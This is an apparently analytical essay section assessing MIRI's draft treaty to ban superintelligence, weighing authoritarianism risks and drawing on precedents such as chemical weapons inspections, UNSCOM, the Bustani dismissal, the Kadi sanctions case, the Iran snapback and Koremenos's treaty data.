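Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They expect a private company to build ASI with little public oversight, perhaps together with government agencies. If the developers managed to make it obey them, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history and could use it to gain and permanently keep unrivalled economic and military power. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban would prevent this and give societies time to set up better governance.

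This reply applies only if somebody can control ASI. MIRI thinks that building it with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe in which nobody is in control. The two dangers arise in different scenarios, so the total risk includes both. A reader who thinks ASI would be uncontrollable can support a ban because of the risk of extinction, while one who thinks developers could control it has to worry about the people giving it orders.

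Scher and colleagues' range of one to ten people is a guess, with no derivation given. The researcher Tom Davidson shares the general concern. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he warns that frontier AI could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree. Scher and colleagues already cite Davidson's work, so his warning is not independent confirmation. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments rather than companies to control frontier AI, possibly through intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". More than ten people might then have a say, but the public might have no more influence than under a private company.

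A ban also gives a few people a lot of power. Under MIRI's draft, the leaders of two countries could together decide who may train a large model anywhere. But to enforce an unjust order, they would need inspectors, soldiers and technicians, any of whom might refuse the order or leak it to the press. Someone who controlled an obedient ASI would depend on far fewer people, because the ASI could do much of this work itself. This is probably the best argument that an abusive ban would be easier to escape than an abusive ASI.

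The ban would still leave present AI in use, and Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI tools well short of ASI. An enforcer could use existing models to search all its opponents' messages. The enforcer would have better models if the ban were adopted in 2030 rather than 2026, so delay also makes abuse of the ban more dangerous.

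Even if MIRI is right that racing is worse, a ban could still carry more risk than necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing carries a 10 percent chance of extinction and a further 5 percent chance of permanent rule by a few people, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. A ban that removed both dangers would be better than racing as long as its own chance of producing a permanent tyranny was below 15 percent. Bans with a 12 percent chance and a 2 percent chance would both meet that test, though the second would be far safer. The comparison with racing can justify accepting some risk from a ban, but not the extra ten points if better clauses could remove them.

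The limit also depends on how well the ban works. If the ban removed only two thirds of the dangers of racing, the limit would fall from 15 percent to 10. The version with a 12 percent chance of tyranny would then be worse than racing, while the version with a 2 percent chance would still be much better, so on these figures the safeguards determine whether the ban is worth having.

MIRI has not yet developed its reply much further. Within about a week of announcing the draft, the team published posts on secret projects, its training limits and countries outside the agreement. By early September 2026, MIRI's list of posts still did not include the post it had promised on authoritarianism.

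### An alliance in place of a government

MIRI's comparison of its agreement to a wartime alliance also answers the charge of world government. Allies keep their own armies and intelligence services, and they have no common government. For example, more than 80 partners joined the campaign against the Islamic State between 2014 and 2019 without creating anything like one. MIRI calls the proposed coalition "temporary" and says its purpose is to gain enough time to solve the problems of ASI, so that the halt can end.

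The coalition would not need every country as a member. MIRI argues that a group controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. A member of its team has suggested that, under a halt, every country with nuclear weapons would have something like a veto. If so, the coalition could not simply command Russia or India, as a world government could.

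The answer works less well for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a seat on the council. If Peru stayed outside, the coalition could decide which chips Peru may buy and bomb a Peruvian data centre it considered dangerous, and Peru would have no vote on either. This would feel much like having its advanced computing governed from abroad. One reader who welcomed MIRI's comparison hoped that the United States and China would keep advanced AI away from everyone "further behind" and share its benefits with their allies. MIRI's draft also forbids the two founders from building ASI, but if they quietly stopped applying that rule to themselves, they would create the arrangement this reader described.

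Wartime alliances are also a mixed precedent for freedom at home. To show how much a country will give up when it feels threatened, MIRI notes that the United States spent more than 40 percent of its yearly output on the Second World War at the peak. The country also gave up legal protections when the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and the Supreme Court upheld the policy of removing them from their homes. The alliance with Britain and the Soviet Union did nothing to prevent this, because alliances rarely limit how members treat their own people. A coalition against ASI would need an explicit clause to protect, say, Chinese-born AI researchers in California from similar suspicion.

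How much force the coalition would need depends on what governments believe about ASI. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless government might gamble if it thought ASI had a 95 percent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Leaders who understood that ASI meant near-certain death would have much less reason to cheat. If most governments shared that view, the coalition would seldom have to threaten anyone.

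MIRI's less hopeful account of the coalition describes a plausible world in which one of the two leading powers is fairly confident of the danger, the other merely has doubts, and some powerful actors want ASI so much that nobody can deter them. The coalition would then have to defeat their projects by force, and the people it attacked would sincerely believe they had done nothing wrong. Publishing good evidence of the danger could win some of them over and reduce the need for force. MIRI's draft makes persuading them harder than necessary by keeping the detailed results of its model tests secret by default.

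## How similar clauses have worked in existing treaties

Governments have already used clauses much like those in MIRI's draft treaty, in treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons and in UN sanctions. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of the draft, but it consists of a few cases that resemble the draft in some respect, and most of them are famous. Clauses that work produce few lawsuits and little news, so the famous cases are more useful for learning how clauses fail than for estimating how often they fail.

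### Challenge inspections

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, but reversed the voting rule. Article IX of the convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Preparations begin at once, and the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The convention's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 of the council's 41 votes, whereas one vote is enough to stop an inspection in MIRI's two-member council.

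The convention also protects the accused state. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote, and MIRI's draft has no such recusal rule. The accused may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will do the job. Their report goes to every member. The council must then consider whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

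These rules are good but largely untested. By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States had publicly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. Syria had been a member of the convention since 2013. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions one of their targets. The convention's inspectors had visited one of the three sites, a research centre at Barzah, in November 2017 and reported nothing suspicious.

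Governments probably avoid requesting inspections because an accuser has to reveal some of its evidence, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and risks a request in return. A low voting threshold removes none of these deterrents, and MIRI's higher threshold would add another. The Syrian case suggests that governments which don't use inspections may still use force.

Rivals inspect each other when inspections are routine. The New START treaty entitled the United States and Russia to 18 inspections a year each, without approval from a council, and together they carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Those inspectors visited declared bases rather than suspected secret sites, so an inspection didn't imply an accusation of cheating. But the cap of 20 inspections a year in MIRI's proposed treaty could work similarly if each founder could use part of the quota without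 the other's consent.

### Inspectors who report home

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. UN resolutions also called on states to provide it with intelligence, so contact with spy agencies was not improper in itself.

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's search to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this information had helped choose targets for the previous month's American and British air strikes. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq that intercepted coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM the intercepts relevant to disarmament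 and kept the rest.

A more serious allegation followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a *Washington Post* report about a video link that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the report, American technicians hid antennas in the link without UNSCOM's knowledge, to pick up conversations between Iraqi commanders that had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. The UN Secretary-General and both men who had led UNSCOM denied any knowledge of the operation. The allegation rests mainly on unnamed officials, whereas the US government admitted much of the earlier one.

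The spying did not by itself end the inspections. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and the inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before the air strikes. But reports of the spying badly damaged UNSCOM's credibility, and inspectors did not return until November 2002.

A panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim proposed changes to UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body for Iraq. The *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommends that the relationship with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", so that governments could give the inspectors information but get none back. The panel also wanted inspectors to be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government, and suggested that a supervisory commission could hear Iraq's complaints about inspections. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new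 commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). The United Nations' organisational plan for UNMOVIC included the rule on civil servants. UNMOVIC's independence made its reports more credible, though it could not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

MIRI's draft does the opposite on both points, since its inspectors at training sites represent the two founders and the CTB passes everything on to the founders. The draft would therefore entitle the United States to much of the kind of information it allegedly took from UNSCOM in secret.

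The drafters' reason is that neither founder would trust an agency's word about the other. That reason did not apply in Iraq, and it is much weaker for a data centre in Brazil or Poland. Negotiators could let the founders exchange raw information about each other's sites and apply the one-way rule everywhere else, so that the founders receive only the inspectors' conclusions about other countries. The founders would then have to trust those conclusions, which might require sending some of their own experts to work as civil servants of the coalition.

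### Removing the head of an agency

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the chemical weapons treaty. Its director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the treaty has no clause on dismissal. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first to hold the post. The members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended.

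Less than two years later, the United States tried to remove Bustani, accusing him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damaging staff morale. He has said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. In March 2002, an American motion of no confidence won 17 votes in the council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the two-thirds of all members it needed. The United States then called a special session of the full conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states present voted to remove him.

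Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's reach. The judges rejected that argument in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003. They held that ending an official's term early is an administrative decision, even if the motives are political. They reasoned that a fixed term protects an agency head's independence, and that a power to dismiss the head at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body.

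The judges set aside Bustani's dismissal and awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had held it for about a year. The damages came from the OPCW, which all its members fund, rather than from the government that had led the campaign against him. The judgment vindicated Bustani and may have made later agency heads harder to dismiss, but it did not undo the change of leadership.

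MIRI's draft would have protected Bustani better in one way, because the United States could not have removed him while China objected. If both had wanted him removed, he would have had less protection, since the draft expressly allows recall and provides no hearing. The tribunal relied on general principles as well as Bustani's contract, so a Director-General dismissed under the draft might still have a case, but only if the coalition accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction, which the draft does not provide for.

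Money is another way to put pressure on an agency. Bustani's lawyers alleged that the United States, which pays about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would pay the coalition's whole regular budget, so either could cripple the CTB without recalling anyone. Having all members contribute, as in the earlier draft, would reduce that danger. Limiting the Director-General to a single, longer term would also help, because one who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the council throughout the first.

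### A court outside the treaty

In October 2001, a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. The committee consists of the members of the Security Council and decides by consensus. It did not give Kadi a hearing or show him any evidence. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation.

Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the regulation. In 2005, a lower European court did only a minimal review, reasoning that the regulation just carried out a UN decision. But in September 2008, the European Court of Justice held that EU laws must respect fundamental rights whatever their origin. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure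 before he could move his money.

The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. In July 2013, the Court of Justice upheld that result and required enough evidence to support at least one of the reasons for a listing. By then the UN committee had already removed him from its list. The dispute had taken almost twelve years.

Meanwhile, the Security Council had begun to change its procedure, partly because governments feared that European courts would make the sanctions unenforceable. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to leave the Al-Qaida list. At first, removal still needed the committee's consensus. Since June 2011, anyone the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep them on it or a member refers the case to the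 full Security Council. A single government that objects can therefore no longer keep a name on the list by itself, and has to take the dispute to the Council in view of the other members.

The committee accepted the Ombudsperson's recommendations throughout the office's first decade, and most of the petitions decided in that time ended in removal from the sanctions list. But the Ombudsperson depends on governments for secret evidence, and a permanent member could probably block a removal that reached the Council. The post was also vacant for almost a year after August 2017, and people on most other UN sanctions lists cannot petition the Ombudsperson.

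Kadi's case suggests that other courts could give people some protection under a treaty that has no court of its own. MIRI's draft would also need national laws. Germany, for instance, would have to pass one before it could punish a researcher or make a company move its chips, and a court could strike that law down. But a court in Berlin could do little about a missile strike, or about a remote switch that the Executive Council controls. People in countries without independent courts could not count on a ruling like Kadi's.

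Delay would also matter more under a superintelligence treaty. Kadi's bank accounts, frozen in 2001, still had value in 2013, but most confiscated AI chips would be obsolete long before a final judgment if the case took that long. An Ombudsperson with short deadlines could help companies and researchers sooner. The 2011 rule is a useful model because it preserves a way to resist a mistaken recommendation without letting a single government block one by doing nothing.

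Judges could require a fair procedure and leave the chips switched off while the government provides one, much as the court in the first Kadi judgment delayed the effect of its ruling for three months. This would partly address the worry supporters of a ban might have that courts would free a dangerous project on a technicality.

### Ending sanctions on Iraq

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with it. A ceasefire resolution of April 1991 made the end of the ban on Iraqi oil exports depend on Iraq's disarmament, but set no date. Lifting the ban therefore required a new decision, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Lawyers sometimes call this a reverse veto, because it keeps an existing measure in force instead of blocking a new one.

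Arms Control Today reported that by early 1999, Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq and rely on monitoring to prevent rearmament, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Amorim and his panel found that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". They also acknowledged that no inspection of a whole country could prove that nothing remained, and that deciding how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgement.

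The decision to lift the UN sanctions on Iraq was left to governments that had aims besides disarmament. The Security Council's resolution made the sanctions depend on Iraq's weapons, but President Clinton said in 1997 that they would last as long as Saddam Hussein did. The Council lifted most of them in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown him. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

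A ban on ASI could be prolonged in a similar way to the Iraq sanctions. Nobody will be able to prove with certainty that ASI is safe to build, so a founder that wants to keep the ban for other reasons will always be able to cite a reasonable doubt. The doubts about Iraq were also reasonable, since it had concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. But the sanctions harmed Iraqis far more than Americans, whereas a ban on ASI would also bind the United States and China. Prolonging it would deprive them of whatever benefits safe ASI could bring, which is a restraint the Iraq sanctions lacked.

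### The end dates and snapback in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that restrictions would not last forever but would also not be easy to escape. The Security Council lifted its sanctions but kept restrictions that would end in stages. An arms embargo was to end in 2020, limits on missiles in 2023, and the Council's involvement in the issue on 18 October 2025. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, some of them for 15 years.

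The Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" clause to deter cheating. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the UN Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions returned automatically, so Russia could not protect Iran by vetoing new ones. Russia would instead have needed enough votes to pass the resolution, and any of the Council's Western permanent members could have vetoed it.

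The end dates made the deal a political target. President Trump called them "totally unacceptable" when the United States left the deal in May 2018. Two years later, his administration tried to trigger the snapback anyway. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said a country that had left the deal could not do so, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The snapback rule survived mainly because almost everyone rejected the attempt together.

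France, Germany and Britain, which were still participants, triggered the snapback in August 2025, less than two months before it would have expired. In September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only 4 votes, with 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's main deadline by six months had the same result, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In the American and European view, the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, but the Russian delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

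The following year showed how much the snapback still depended on cooperation. Russia and China insisted that all UN measures had expired in October 2025 and treated the sanctions committee as if it no longer existed. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the committee's panel of expert monitors. They could do this because the committee works by consensus. In September 2026, The National (2026) described the committee as largely paralysed, with no chair and no panel.

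The United States proposed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate. It received 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The two governments repeated their argument that the UN measures no longer existed (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The snapback clause had removed the ordinary veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but not from decisions about monitoring them.

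Drafters of an ASI treaty could learn from both parts of this history. If a restriction lapses automatically, whoever controls the licences and switches must also automatically lose the power to enforce it. Otherwise a company could have a legal right to use chips that the CTB still refused to turn on. Restrictions that return automatically would likewise need inspectors whose mandate and funding did not depend on a new vote.

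A fixed end date also gives governments a reason to use a power before they lose it. France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback partly because Iran had seriously reduced its cooperation, but they might have waited longer if the snapback had not been about to expire. Negotiators who put a sunset clause on emergency powers should therefore expect some governments to use those powers shortly before the deadline.

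### Reporting a strike to the Security Council

Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for their Protective Actions. The main existing limit on such strikes is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that acts under the article must immediately report what it has done to the Security Council. Governments have long disagreed about whether the article also permits a strike before an attack and, if so, how imminent the attack must be.

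On 12 June 2025, the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it, because the board decides by majority. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. A few days before the American strikes, the IAEA's head had said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one.

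In a letter to the Security Council on 27 June, the United States described the strikes as collective self-defence with Israel, intended to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop the threat that it would obtain and use a nuclear weapon. The United States thus met the duty to report, at least roughly. But the Charter does not require a report to include evidence, and no procedure obliges the Council to rule on one. The Council met several times and made no finding on whether the strikes were lawful. The United States could have vetoed a condemnation.

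Reports can still have some value. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the absence of a report can suggest that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Other governments can also compare a state's published purpose with what it does next. In June 2025, the American defence secretary said the strikes on Iran were not about regime change, and on the same day President Trump publicly asked why there should not be one. MIRI's draft forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, but if officials contradicted each other like this, each side in a dispute could quote a different one.

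The American part of the June strikes lasted one night, and a ceasefire followed within days, so the strikes at first looked like the limited action that MIRI has in mind. In February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. Reuters (2026) reported that the United States, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, used a Council meeting on 12 March to defend the war. A day earlier, the Council had voted 13 to none to condemn Iran's retaliation against its Gulf neighbours. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting got four votes, according to Security Council Report. Iran's attacks on countries that had not attacked it deserved scrutiny, but the Council never ruled on the strikes that had started the war.

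MIRI's draft places more requirements on an attacker than Article 51 of the UN Charter does, but a founder that attacked could probably block the Executive Council's review, just as a permanent member can veto action by the UN Security Council. The other members' promise not to retaliate would also make a strike less risky for the attacker than it is today, when the target's allies are free to respond.

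Force can also deprive enforcers of information they need. According to The National, Britain's ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that Iran had not let IAEA inspectors into nuclear sites since June 2025. France had complained a year earlier that nobody could confirm the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Chips are harder to trace and easier to move than a large enrichment plant, so a coalition that bombed one data centre might lose track of several others.

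### What a random sample of treaties adds

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied the clauses in a random sample of 234 agreements that governments had registered with the UN, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004, and more than two thirds come from the last three decades of the twentieth century (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). The table combines her figures with those from *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) and *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016). An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty.

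| Clause | Share of sampled agreements | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duration | More than half | No |
| Withdrawal | 70 percent | Yes, with the loss of covered chips |
| Escape clause | 19 percent | No general clause |
| Procedure for disputes | About half | Yes, ending at the Executive Council |
| Monitoring | Just over half | Yes |

On these figures, MIRI's draft is unusual in lasting indefinitely, but not in lacking a court. About half the agreements have no procedure for disputes, and some of the others only encourage friendly negotiations. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no time limit, no escape clause and no right to withdraw. MIRI's draft formally differs from those 13 because it has a withdrawal clause, though probably few withdrawal clauses have such serious consequences for a country that uses them.

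The averages vary widely by subject. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. International organisations help monitor 63 percent of the disarmament agreements but less than a quarter of other security agreements. Formal punishments are much less common in security agreements than in economic ones. Koremenos also expects powerful states to demand special voting rights before they will pay for an agreement or carry it out. The founders' vetoes in MIRI's draft are therefore a normal condition of their participation, though they can still be harmful.

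Koremenos argues that governments choose end dates when they are very uncertain how an agreement will turn out, and reports strong statistical support. An end date can also make a promise more believable, because a state is more likely to keep its word for five years than forever. In her main example, coffee-exporting countries agreed on quotas for a limited period in 1962 and then renegotiated them several times. Brazil accepted a cut in its share from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent by 1983 as its rivals grew, and the cooperation outlasted each separate agreement.

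The theory seems to favour an end date for an ASI ban because ASI is so uncertain, but the uncertainty in the coffee trade was mostly about who would gain. If coffee talks failed, prices fell, and the negotiators could try again the next year. Failure to renew an ASI ban might lead to a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again.

The sample is also better evidence of how governments write treaties than of what the clauses achieve. It leaves out treaties that negotiators failed to conclude, and the statistical tests check whether a clause fits the problem the states faced, not how often an enforcer abused its powers. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises work by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance have often fallen short of their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms were the main feature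 drafters could change to improve them. That finding supports giving an ASI treaty a strong enforcer but provides no evidence on how to restrain one.

Koremenos also uses the negotiations over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case study. The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to let it lapse immediately, so a disagreement could not suddenly end the restrictions.

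That vote gave countries without nuclear weapons some influence over those that had them. In 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process, promised to conclude a ban on nuclear tests, and supported a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Disappointed countries could not threaten to withhold another extension, because they had already agreed to a permanent one. A series of fixed extensions would have let them bargain again.
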